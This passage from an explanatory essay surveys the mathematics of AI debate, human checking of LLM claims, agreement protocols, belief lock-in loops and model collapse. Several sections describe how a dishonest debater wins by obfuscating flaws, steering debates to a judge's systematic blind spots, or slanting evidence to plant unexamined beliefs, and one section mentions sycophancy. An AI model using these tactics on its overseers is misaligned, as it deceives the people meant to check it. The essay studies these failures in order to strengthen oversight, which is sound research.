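The 2018 theorem also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half of Alice's answer is false. In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described how Bob can lose when he doesn't know. Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes. Both debaters can use the Miller–Rabin test to learn quickly that x is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice claims that x is prime anyway. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob knows that at least one of these ten claims is false, but he would have to factor x to say which, and the security of RSA encryption depends on nobody being able to do that quickly. He guesses a range, Alice splits it again, and after a few rounds the judge is almost certainly looking at a range with no factor in it, so the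 judge rules for Alice.

This is an obfuscated argument, in which a false claim is split up so that both debaters know there is a flaw somewhere but neither can find it. Doubly-efficient debate, a remedy from 2024, requires Alice to write out her whole argument in a form that a human could judge. Bob can then beat her without needing much more computing power than she has. But for a large computer program, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, and the debate would no longer be short.

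*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debate but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then say whether one of his probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she gets the direction right, she scores in proportion to the size of his error. In the last round, the human's verdict replaces Bob's probabilities.

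Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob says exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Together, his figures imply that Alice's whole claim is false, but if she picks a true subclaim, his figure for it is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again one level down, his error shrinks to 0.01. Alice can no longer win by hiding a flaw from both of them, because she, not Bob, now has to point to a mistake.

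A dishonest Bob could use the same trick against ten subclaims that are all true. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most of them do, ρ is 4. To deny that conclusion outright, Bob must be wrong by at least 1/4 about some study, and Alice can point to that error. If all ten steps of an argument must hold, ρ is 10, and Bob can deny the conclusion outright with an error of only 0.1 per step. The 100-step proof in the previous section would have a ρ of 100.

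The second assumption is that an honest Alice can answer every subquestion that her argument raises. If each assumption fails on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is the number of rounds, then Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly in every equilibrium of the kind the theorem covers. This condition is demanding. With ρ = 4, five rounds and ε = 1%, guaranteeing that 95% of the answers are right requires each assumption to fail on no more than about 2.4 questions in a million. Bob's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each split has to produce only a few subclaims.

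If an argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it even if it is true. This is a reasonable price when the steps are matters of opinion, since a conclusion that collapses when one of a hundred rough judgements shifts slightly deserves suspicion. It is a much higher price for long chains of exact reasoning, although a formal proof checker may be able to handle some of those. (The theorem itself needed correcting. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong, and three of the paper's authors found and repaired the error.)

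Four of the same researchers have since found a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob first asks whether Alice's argument is too fragile, and if it is, she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those on which the conclusion depends most. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her, but most of the 99 do not. Then at least 17 of her 66 do not support her, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking one of these at random, without knowing which they are. Her argument would be too fragile if she claimed only 50 of the 99, because a single bad paper would overturn the majority and Bob would have to check all 50.

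The amount of debate needed therefore depends on how fragile the argument is. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims at each of three levels, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4 at each level, one debate exposes a false conclusion with probability at least 1/64, and about 300 repetitions expose it with probability 99%. For every question, honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Under the earlier protocol, the only guarantee was that for each dishonest Alice, some Bob beats her on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can manage with fundamentally fewer than about ρ^d questions to the human.

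### A judge who makes systematic errors

In all these proofs, the human's answer to the final small question counts as the truth. So if both debaters know that the engineer who overlooks seepage will misjudge a question about it, a dishonest Alice can steer the debate to that question and win.

In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Geoffrey Irving models the fallible human as an oracle, a box that takes a question and returns an answer. Asking the same question repeatedly corrects for random errors. For systematic errors, he assumes that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. As before, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may also choose a set of questions, making up at most a fraction ε of μ, and replace the human's answers to them with any answers he likes.

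With unlimited debaters, Alice can then win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. This protects the judge if the judge's real mistakes fit within the fraction ε. Bob could then name the set containing exactly those mistakes and correct them all. An argument that survives everything Bob might do survives this too, so it would also have won in front of a judge who made no mistakes. If the underlying debate is sound for such a judge, the statement is true. Bob doesn't need to know where the mistakes are, since Alice has to be ready for every possibility.

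A human judge's error rate depends on which questions she is asked. Suppose 1% of the questions that come up in ordinary dam inspections concern seepage, and an engineer gets 80% of those wrong and 0.2% of the rest. Her overall error rate is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.002, or about 1%. If trained debaters have learned where she is weak, and 60% of the questions they put to her concern seepage, her error rate becomes 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.002, or about 48%.

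| | Ordinary inspections | Trained debates |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about seepage | 1% | 60% |
| Her answers that are wrong | 1% | 48% |

If the 1% allowance refers to the questions in the debates, Bob can overwrite only one answer in a hundred while nearly half are wrong, so the guarantee fails because its assumption is false. If it refers to ordinary inspections, it covers all her mistakes but also lets Bob overwrite every answer about seepage, right or wrong. Those make up 60% of her answers in the debates, so an honest Alice could hardly ever establish anything that depends on seepage. Irving argues more generally that a low error rate on the questions people normally get is not enough for safety, because debaters may concentrate on an unusual subset of them. Developers can at least observe which questions trained debaters ask, whereas they may not know the natural distribution of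 questions at all.

The proposal also needs a practical way for Bob to specify his set, since a list covering every possible question would be far too long. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start of the debate and starting afresh from that copy each time to ask whether to reject a given question. Sampling questions from μ would show whether the copy rejects too many. The copy would need to have thought through a great deal in advance, and Irving does not know how to avoid that. He is also unsure how much of the guarantee holds when the debaters have limited computing power.

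Wei Dai, who had asked why companies had not amplified their models, raised two objections in the comments. First, he did not see how an experiment could verify ε, since many of the questions that matter have no independent answer to compare with the human's. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers, and if μ is known, comparing these with the ordinary judge's answers helps estimate ε. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on a task such as safety research, then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this second option "isn't amazing". The highest ε that still allows progress may be lower than the judge's actual error rate. The first option is stronger, but it can't reveal mistakes that the expert team makes too.

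Dai's second objection concerned which true claims can still win. In the example, the human is replaced by an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program, T. If ε is a fraction of all possible programs, those relevant to T are a tiny share, so Bob can overwrite the oracle's answers about all of them. Alice then loses even when she is right, unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. Dai added that this assumes Bob chooses his set after seeing the question, as he does in the version with a saved copy.

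The analogy is harshest when the distribution is very broad and the question narrow. If ε is instead a fraction of the questions that could arise in the debate, some truths can still be established. With 99 equally likely questions, one per paper, an allowance of 5% lets Bob overwrite four answers, which is enough to overturn a majority of 50 papers but not a majority of 66. Arguments in which many separate judgements support the conclusion, and no small group of them decides it, also do well under stability. But if the engineer's training makes her misread most of the papers in the same way, she makes more errors than any allowance under which Alice could still win.

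### When the human carries out the checks

Most people who use an AI system question a single model, without a second one arguing against it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses this situation. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Zhang and colleagues replace the error-free program that serves as the verifier in the classical theory with a person who makes mistakes.

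Their analysis uses two bounds for each check. The first, q, is the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, whatever the AI says. The second, c, is the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim is sure to fail only if the check would catch it and the person gets the check right, so it passes with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q).

The person first chooses δ, the highest risk of accepting a false claim that she will tolerate. Each time the claim passes a check, she multiplies together the bounds from the checks so far. She accepts the claim once the product is at most δ, and rejects it if any check fails or she runs out of rounds. The chance that she ever accepts a false claim is then at most δ, even if the AI adapts its answers to everything she has asked. A true claim must also pass every check, so if the AI answers adequately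 with probability at least a, her chance of accepting a true claim after n checks is at least (a × c)^n.

In a worked example, Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check whether an AI has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly. The person can redo the multiplication or use a shortcut called Freivalds' check, which multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of numbers and compares the results. A wrong answer passes a correctly performed check at most half the time. If the person performs the check correctly 99.1% of the time, the chance that a wrong answer passes is at most 1 − 0.991 × 0.5, or about 0.504, for one check and 0.504 to the fifth power, or about 3.3%, for five. Zhang and colleagues give both methods the same total effort and set targets of accepting a false answer at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time.

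| Review | False answer accepted, at most | True answer accepted, at least | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redo the multiplication once | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

The advantage comes from assumed figures for how mentally taxing each task is. If the full multiplication is half as taxing as assumed, it also meets both targets and accepts true answers 96.6% of the time.

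The method also works much less well when a false claim may be wrong in only one place. Their other example is an organiser who checks a conference schedule for clashes by picking requirements at random. If a bad schedule breaks one of 200 requirements, each random check has only a 1-in-200 chance of finding the clash. Even an organiser who makes no mistakes would need 598 random checks to reduce the risk of missing it to 5%, whereas she could go through the whole list once with 200. If she performs each check correctly 99% of the time, she needs 604 random checks, and her guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule falls to about 0.2%.

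The bound c also has to hold for every check, whatever has happened before it. An organiser who slips at random satisfies this, but one who always misreads times given in another time zone does not, because once she has drawn such an entry, she has almost no chance of checking it correctly. The theorem excludes systematic error by assumption, while Irving's protocol is designed to tolerate it. However, Zhang and colleagues need neither an opponent nor agreement about a distribution of questions, as long as the task has a sound random check. Multiplication and schedules have one, but it is hard to think of one for "this policy will reduce poverty".

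### What a correct verdict leaves open

Even a protocol that always gives the right verdict may leave the judge with other false beliefs. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and Alice, one of the debaters, can prove it in several ways. She chooses the evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. The judge rules correctly but also forms a view about who is to blame, a question nobody has debated.

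Holland and colleagues study this in a debate where Alice reports a probability at each step and Bob can challenge any report that is too far off. If she slants every report slightly, by less than Bob can reliably detect, her chance of winning barely changes. But the information the transcript carries about the side issue grows with the number of steps and the square of the slant, so a slant half as large needs four times as many steps to convey the same amount.

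Their partial remedy lets Bob also challenge the average error over a run of recent steps. Averaging cancels random errors but preserves a steady slant, so a window of 100 steps can expose slants about a tenth as large as those a single step would expose. This requires more work from the judge and addresses only this one strategy. The mathematics measures how much a transcript reveals about the side issue. That information could be true, so the result doesn't establish that anyone would be misled. It shows that rewarding correct verdicts leaves a debater free to choose among many winning arguments.

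### From ideal play to trained models

To apply a theorem about ideal play to a trained model, one has to show that training finds the best strategies, which Irving and colleagues listed in 2018 as a separate hope. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could use Alice's average score to tell whether training had worked, since a dishonest Alice cannot score above a known threshold. But this limit holds only if Bob plays nearly as well as he can. If his training has stalled, a dishonest Alice may score well too.

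Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, that the earlier proofs assume the debaters know how the judge decides. In training, the debaters have to work this out from her verdicts, without ever seeing the true answers. In one example, the debate is about a single yes-or-no question, and Alice has two possible arguments. One leads the judge to the right answer whatever Bob says. If Alice makes the other, the judge accepts Bob's reply. Alice picks an answer and an argument at random and keeps both until she loses.

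One time in four, Alice starts with the wrong answer and the argument that lets Bob decide. Bob could fix this by objecting. But if he is trained to minimise his worst-case losses, every strategy counts as equally good, because he loses every round against a perfect Alice whatever he does. Agreeing with everything is therefore optimal by this measure, and if Bob does that, the wrong answer wins forever. Lechner and colleagues propose scoring Bob only on rounds that he could have won. Objecting every time is then a good strategy for him, and Alice makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

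This better target doesn't always help. In another of their examples, opposing debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's standard make at most one mistake. This is a problem for debate, whose original appeal was that it might work on AIs that do not share the judge's aims. Occasional misjudgements can also do disproportionate damage. In ordinary online learning, k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes in the long run. Lechner and colleagues construct debate problems where a learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but a number proportional to k × d if the judge gets k rounds wrong.

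Their model is abstract and its examples are built to make a point, so it can't show how often trained debaters get stuck. Measuring that takes experiments, and the results so far are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised one AI judge's accuracy and may have lowered another's.

Researchers have also tried to state everything that would have to be true before a developer could rely on debate. They borrowed a format from industries such as aviation called the safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concludes that its own argument "is not strong with current techniques" and that developers need much better techniques before they can depend on it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment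 safety cases because they tend to justify a system after its developers have built it, whereas safety-critical industries consider hazards throughout a system's life.

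## Mathematical models of reasoners who keep learning from each other

Unlike a debate, which ends with a verdict, a correction loop continues, and each round starts from beliefs that earlier rounds have changed. Theorists have modelled this in several ways, with results that seem to conflict. In one model, the reasoners soon agree and become more accurate. In another, they settle on a false belief, and in a third, they drift back to whatever they assumed before they saw any evidence. The models differ mainly in how much information about the truth the reasoners keep receiving and in what they take each other's messages to be.

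| Model | What the reasoners pass on | Contact with the truth | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Predictions about one case at a time | Both learn the outcome of every case | Near agreement, with falling error |
| Lock-in | Beliefs that others mistake for fresh evidence | New measurements in every round | A fixed, wrong belief if trust is high enough |
| Iterated learning | Examples that the last learner produced | None after the first learner | The learners' starting assumptions |
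| Weak data | A model's own answers, after a check | An exact check on every answer, and some correct answers from outside | Nearly all answers correct |

### Two forecasters who correct each other

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot agree to disagree if they start from the same prior (the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence) and update it by Bayes' rule. If their current probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, meaning that both people know them, both know that they both know them, and so on, the two probabilities must be equal. Later work showed that such people can reach this agreement by taking turns stating their probabilities. In 2005 Scott Aaronson proved that the number of messages needed for rough agreement does not depend on how complicated the subject is.

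No real person or AI has a perfect prior that matches someone else's. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) gets much the same result from a weaker assumption. In its example, a doctor works with a predictive model that has learned from far more patients than she has met, but she can observe things it has no record of, such as how a patient reacts to touch. For each patient, the model gives the probability of, say, a certain infection. The doctor replies with her own probability, the model revises its prediction, and they continue until two successive predictions differ by no more than ε. Then both learn whether the patient had the infection and move on to the next patient.

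The weaker assumption is calibration within the conversation. If the model is calibrated in this sense, then among all the patients for whom the doctor said 60% in one round and the model said 80% in the next, 80% have the infection. The doctor has to meet the same condition when she responds to the model.

Disagreement then improves accuracy. For those patients, the average squared error is 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.20 for the doctor's 60% and 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 for the model's 80%. The improvement, 0.04, is the square of the 0.2 gap between the two predictions. So whenever the gap is larger than ε, the next prediction's average squared error is lower by more than ε². If at least a fraction δ of conversations are still going, the average error over all patients falls by at least δε² per round. That error starts no higher than 1 and can't go below 0, so there can be at most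 1/(δε²) such rounds.

With ε and δ both at 0.1, the doctor's and the model's predictions come within ten percentage points of each other for 90% of patients after at most 1,000 rounds, or 2,000 if their calibration is slightly imperfect. This bound is loose, because a calibrated first prediction already has an average squared error of at most 0.25, which lowers the 1,000 rounds to 250.

Acquiring the calibration is harder. Collina and colleagues give an efficient method that converts any predictive model into one that meets the condition, whoever it talks to. The number of patients required grows as 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is a billion at these settings before any constant factor. A hospital that saw 100 such patients a day would take about 27,000 years to reach that number. This too is a worst case, and real data may require far fewer patients. The theorem also assumes that the doctor is calibrated,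 which no algorithm can ensure.

Calibration here is measured against what actually happened to the patients. Both parties learn the outcome of every case, so the protocol includes an outside check.

### What agreement can leave out

Even perfect forecasters can agree on a forecast that is less accurate than their combined information allows. Suppose a dam is at risk when exactly one of its two valves is open, and each valve is equally likely to be open or shut. The engineer can see the first valve, and her AI assistant has a reading from the second. Both put the risk at 50%. Their estimates are calibrated, and because they agree, the conversation ends in the first round. If they had told each other what they knew about the valves, they would have known for certain whether the dam was at risk. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an abstract version of this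 example and traces the problem back to work from 1982.

They also identify a condition under which agreement does pool information. If some rule that uses both parties' information can beat a constant guess, at least one party must be able to beat that guess alone, if only slightly. The valves violate this condition because each reading is useless without the other. The condition holds when the evidence adds up, as when the engineer's crack measurements and the assistant's rainfall data each raise the risk by some amount. Their agreed prediction will then be at least as accurate as the best weighted sum of everything the two have observed. This guarantee holds for two perfect Bayesians whatever prior they share.

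The doctor and the model reach agreement sooner if they only say which treatment they would choose. The earlier paper's bound then falls from 1,000 rounds to 100 at the same settings. But a recommendation contains less information than a probability. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, construct a task in which the missing information leads to wrong decisions. Alice and Bob hold alternate clues in a chain, and each clue's meaning depends on the clues before it. In one case, Alice's first clue puts the probability of "yes" at 70%. Bob learns this and combines it with his clue, which lowers the probability to 55%. Alice can work out his clue from the 55%, and her second clue lowers the probability to 45%, so the right decision is "no". If they had exchanged only decisions, both would have kept saying "yes". In this three-clue task, exchanging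 only decisions leads to the wrong choice a quarter of the time.

Stated probabilities help only if they match how often the statements turn out to be right. Shi and colleagues also had pairs of language models solve mazes, with each model seeing only part of the maze. Asking the models to state probabilities often worked no better than asking them to name a move. When the researchers adjusted the probabilities to match how often past statements had been right, performance improved for every model they tested. Their theory also covers sycophancy, where an agent shifts its report toward whatever the previous speaker said. A correction can undo this shift as long as the report still depends on the agent's own evidence, but not if the agent only repeats the previous speaker. Fitting the correction requires past cases with known answers, so the outside check is needed here as well.

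In the valve example, certainty falls to a coin toss, and in larger problems the loss can be far worse. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) describes games in which players could earn almost the full reward with perfect play but earn only a small fraction of it when they follow an agreement protocol. In these games, one answer brings a slightly higher reward than the others if it is right, so all the players favour it from the start. Because they already agree, their messages never reveal what they know. The paper also proves that agreement does guarantee reasonable decisions in games of low complexity.

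Many people may also agree because they have all consulted the same AI. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) analyses rational people who judge a claim one after another, each with some private evidence, the earlier judgements and a single AI verdict that everyone sees. If the AI is at least as reliable as anyone's private evidence, everyone repeats its verdict, so their judgements together contain no more information than that verdict, however many people judge the claim. An onlooker who does not know this will be far too confident. If private evidence is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, an onlooker who treats ten matching judgements as independent would put the odds that they are right at about 4,800 to 1, when the real odds are 4 to 1.

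### Lock-in through circulating beliefs

The onlooker in that example counts the same evidence ten times, but the mistake doesn't spread. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe an AI and a group of people who each make this mistake when learning from the other, in a cycle that repeats. They call the outcome lock-in, a state in which a belief has become so entrenched that new evidence no longer changes it.

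Their model has N members, one AI and N − 1 people, who want to know some quantity, such as how fast a dam leaks. In every round, each member measures it again, with an independent random error. Each member has a private estimate, which is the average of their own measurements, and a combined belief, which mixes that estimate with what they have heard. The AI hears every person's combined belief and multiplies the person's claimed confidence by a trust weight λ1. Each person hears the AI's combined belief and multiplies its confidence by λ2. People do not talk to one another.

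It is convenient to count confidence in measurements, so that a member who has made t measurements and heard nothing has a confidence of t. Write h for the confidence of a person's combined belief and a for that of the AI's. In round t,

h(t) = t + λ2 × a(t − 1)

a(t) = t + (N − 1) × λ1 × h(t − 1).

Putting the second equation into the first gives

h(t) = t + λ2 × (t − 1) + (N − 1)λ1λ2 × h(t − 2).

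The last term is an echo. People's confidence from two rounds ago has gone to the AI, been added up there and come back looking like new support. If (N − 1)λ1λ2 is less than 1, each echo is weaker than the one before and they die away. If it is greater than 1, the echoes grow exponentially, whereas real measurements accumulate at a steady rate and count for less and less. The threshold is therefore

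(N − 1)λ1λ2 = 1.

With 101 members, the group is exactly at the threshold when both weights are 0.1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. So the group would be above the threshold even if each side gave the other's claims a weight only slightly higher than 0.1.

| Both trust weights | (N − 1)λ1λ2 | A person's confidence after 20 rounds | Combined beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 27 measurements | Converge on the truth |
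| 0.1 | 1 | 120 measurements | Converge, with growing overconfidence |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1,050,000 measurements | Settle on a wrong value |

After 20 rounds a person has made 20 measurements, and the whole group has made 2,020. With weights of 0.2 she is nevertheless as confident as if she had made a million, so her next measurement has almost no effect. Her belief is stuck near whatever the first few rounds suggested. Qiu and colleagues show that above the threshold the combined beliefs converge on the true value with probability zero, and that at or below it they converge with probability one. (The theorem as printed refers to the private estimates, but those converge on the truth however much anyone trusts anyone else. The proof in the appendix is about the combined beliefs.)

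A group's belief may end up close to the truth even if it never becomes exactly right. With 101 members and weights of 0.2, the final error is typically only 7% to 9% as large as the error in a single measurement, because the AI averages over 100 people before the beliefs stop changing. A person working alone would need about 130 to 200 measurements to do as well, though she would then go on improving. The group's final error is this small because the measurements contain only random errors. If every instrument read low, the group would settle on a low value, but so would each person working alone. The theorem therefore shows that circulation can make a group stop learning and become far too confident. How wrong the group ends up depends on its early evidence.

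Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, simulated both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and included whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority read the group's opinions and stated a view, and the simulated people then updated their opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. In one run, opinions that began in two camps were close together after 200 rounds.

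The simulations support the theorem less than they seem to. The topics are matters of opinion with no answer to compare against, so the runs could show convergence but not convergence on a falsehood. No new evidence ever arrived, although the theorem's main claim is that beliefs freeze in spite of new evidence. The instructions told the simulated people that the authority was an expert, and that they must take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex. That alone could push opinions toward the extremes. (The paper also looks for signs of the loop in real chatbot conversations.)

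### Whether anyone would discount the echo

The trust weights discount everything a source claims by the same factor, whether it is new or not. So a person in the model may give the AI's claims only a fifth of their stated weight and still not consider how much of the AI's belief came from her. Qiu and colleagues think this is realistic because developers train models on people's preferences as though models had not influenced those preferences, and many users regard a chatbot as an objective third party.

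Small changes to the assumption make a large difference. If people told the AI only what they had measured themselves, the AI would not receive its own beliefs back from them, and a person would at worst count her own measurements twice. The AI's trust in each person could also fall as the group grows. If the AI treats 100 people's beliefs together as worth one typical belief, so that λ1 is 1/(N − 1), the threshold becomes λ2 = 1, and lock-in requires people to give the AI's beliefs more weight than the AI gives them. The paper concedes that people tend to give each member of a larger group less weight.

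In this model, the frozen belief would also fade if trust collapsed, because members rebuild their combined beliefs in every round. If both weights fell from 0.2 to 0.05, the echo would shrink to a quarter of its size every two rounds, and about 20 rounds would undo 20 rounds of build-up. Qiu and colleagues prove that lock-in survives slow changes in trust, but only if trust stays above the threshold throughout.

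Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, tried to train language models to ignore repeated evidence. The models read a set of reports about a yes-or-no question and then gave a probability. Each report was identified in the text as either a new observation or a repeat of an earlier one. Because the setting was artificial, the researchers could calculate the correct probability each time. They trained two small models to keep their answer unchanged when a report added nothing new, and to adjust it for new evidence by the same amount however often the old evidence had been repeated.

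For comparison, they trained the same models on correct answers alone. After eight repetitions of old evidence, those models had drifted by about one unit of log-odds, enough to turn a 50% estimate into about 73%. The new training cut the drift by about 90%, which would leave the estimate near 52%. It also reduced the error in responses to new evidence by 41% in one model and 44% in the other, so the models had not simply become less responsive to all evidence. The comparison models had barely distinguished copies from new observations, even though the text labelled them.

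Huang and colleagues then fed the model's views back to it through simulated people, who repeated a view more often when the model was more confident. Drift and final errors again fell by well over half. This is good evidence against the claim that AI systems must double-count, but the training depends on labels that are seldom available. When the dam engineer tells a chatbot that the spillway is probably fine, she may not remember that she got the idea from a chatbot last month, and the chatbot may have no record of it. The training does not address how to trace where a claim came from, and the study involved no real people.

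*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) models a different danger. People in the model receive an initial signal and no new evidence after that. They average their beliefs with their neighbours', and an AI trained on those beliefs feeds a summary back to everyone. The eventual consensus can only be a mixture of the initial beliefs, so the AI influences it by changing how much each person's belief counts. The consensus goes wrong if the AI gives too much weight to people who happened to start with poor information, not because confidence spirals upward.

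### Chains of learners

In the third kind of model, each learner passes examples to the next, as when developers train a new language model on text that the last one wrote. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) recounts the main theorem, which Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007. If every learner follows Bayes' rule, starts with the same prior, and learns only from the previous learner's examples, their beliefs converge on that prior, whatever the truth is.

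An example with two hypotheses shows why. Suppose inspectors work at a dam one after another. Before seeing any evidence, each thinks there is an 80% chance that the dam is sound and a 20% chance that it leaks. The first inspector reads an instrument that is right 80% of the time, reaches a conclusion, and writes a one-word report that matches her conclusion 80% of the time. The second inspector sees only this report, treats it as she would have treated the instrument, and writes a report for the third.

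By Bayes' rule, a report of "sound" raises an inspector's probability that the dam is sound to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. A report of "leaks" lowers it to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16), or 50%. Each inspector then samples her conclusion, adopting "sound" with that probability.

| Inspector | Concludes "sound" if the dam is sound | Concludes "sound" if the dam leaks |
|---|---|---|
| First | 85.3% | 58.8% |
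| Second | 81.4% | 74.4% |
| Third | 80.4% | 78.5% |
| Fourth | 80.1% | 79.6% |

By the fourth inspector, the actual state of the dam makes almost no difference to what anyone believes about it. The probability that an inspector concludes "sound" settles at 80%. Once one inspector reaches that probability, her successor receives "sound" and "leaks" exactly as often as an 80% prior would predict, so, averaged over the two reports, the successor also concludes "sound" with a probability of 80%. From any other starting point, each handover closes about three-quarters of the remaining gap. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) compares this process to Gibbs sampling, a standard way of drawing samples from a probability distribution by alternating between two quantities.

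The inspectors' only mistake is to treat a predecessor's report as if it were a direct observation of the dam. Psychologists have used this effect to find out what people already assume. In a 2007 experiment by Kalish and colleagues, each person in a chain learned how one quantity depended on another from the previous person's answers. Within four generations, the answers had converged on a straight upward line, whatever relationship the first person had been shown.

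The result depends on learners sampling their hypotheses. Ren, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, study learners who always adopt the most probable hypothesis. A chain of such learners ends at a peak of the prior and loses all the alternatives. If the inspectors' prior for "sound" were slightly above 80%, "sound" would remain more probable even after a report of "leaks", so every inspector would conclude "sound" every time. Language models may either sample or choose the most probable hypothesis, and which they do determines where the chain ends.

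Ren and colleagues add a step in which learners apply what they have learned to a task and discard hypotheses that fail. The chain then ends at the most favoured of the remaining hypotheses. If filling the reservoir would expose a leak, the learners discard the false hypothesis and the chain ends at the truth, however strong the original prejudice.

New evidence also partly prevents the loss of information along the chain. Suppose each inspector reads the instrument herself as well as the report, and gives the two equal weight. However long the line, inspectors then conclude "sound" 87% of the time if the dam is sound and 61% if it leaks. The difference no longer disappears, but it stays modest because a one-word report can't pass on everything that earlier inspectors learned. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) studies chains of this kind, in which each learner receives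 a limited message and also observes the truth directly. Learning was faster when each learner had two observations instead of one.

### How much outside signal is enough

Earlier work found that training a language model repeatedly on its own answers can make it stop improving or deteriorate, which researchers call model collapse. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) prove in *Escaping Collapse* that a surprisingly poor source of outside answers can prevent this, and can even bring the model close to perfection on the questions it trains on.

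Each round has four steps:

1. The model answers every question k times.
2. A checker marks the answers, and one correct answer per question goes into the training data.
3. Questions that received no correct answer go to an outside source, such as a person, who answers at least a fraction β of them correctly. These answers go into the training data unchecked, with a small total weight α.
4. Developers train the next model on everything collected so far.

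The number of questions that still lack a correct answer falls by at least a fraction β in each round. If β is 5%, at most 0.95⁶⁰ of the questions, or about 5%, still lack one after 60 rounds. Once a correct answer is in the data, the new model gives it at least some of the time. The checker will probably find it among k attempts, and it then goes back into the data with more weight. The outside source therefore has to supply a correct answer to a question only once, and it doesn't have to identify which of its answers are correct, because the checker does that.

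The theorem gives the number of rounds T that are enough for the model to be right with a probability of at least 1 − ε on a question picked at random from the set:

T ≥ log(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1.

The number of attempts k must be at least (2 log T + log |P|)/β, where |P| is the number of questions. The following results assume 10,000 questions, a target of 95% and α equal to ε.

| Outside answers that are correct | Rounds | Attempts per question in each round |
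|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13 | 29 |
| 5% | 115 | 375 |
| 1% | 570 | 2,191 |

So an outside source that is wrong 95% of the time is enough for the guarantee to hold. If β or α is zero, the guarantee disappears, because nothing can introduce a correct answer that the model would never have produced. Amin and colleagues also found in experiments that outside answers helped more when developers used them for the hardest questions.

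The conditions are stronger than the 5% suggests, because the source must answer a fraction β of *any* set of questions correctly, including those still unanswered. An engineer who answers 95% of questions about dams correctly but always gets seepage wrong fails this condition. With each round, a larger share of the unanswered questions is about seepage, and on those her β is zero. The theorem allows many errors, as long as the source doesn't always fail on a particular kind of question.

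The proof also assumes that the checker never makes a mistake. In the 5% case, the checker has to mark 10,000 × 375 × 115 answers, or about 430 million. A program can do this when marking means running code or verifying a sum, but no group of people could. If a second AI marked the answers, the proof would guarantee only that the model ends up giving answers the second AI accepts. Amin and colleagues leave uncertain or costly checking to future work. The proof also requires the trained model to reproduce the data exactly, and it covers only the questions in the training set, so it does not show that the model will do well on new ones.

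## Experiments on splitting hard questions into easy ones

Iterated amplification relies on decomposition, or splitting hard questions into easier ones. To test whether this preserves accuracy, researchers take questions with known answers, have people or models answer them in pieces, and count the correct answers. Since 2018 they have done this with a computer program that split the questions, with groups of people who each saw only one piece, and with chains of language models.

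### Five puzzles and a program in place of the human

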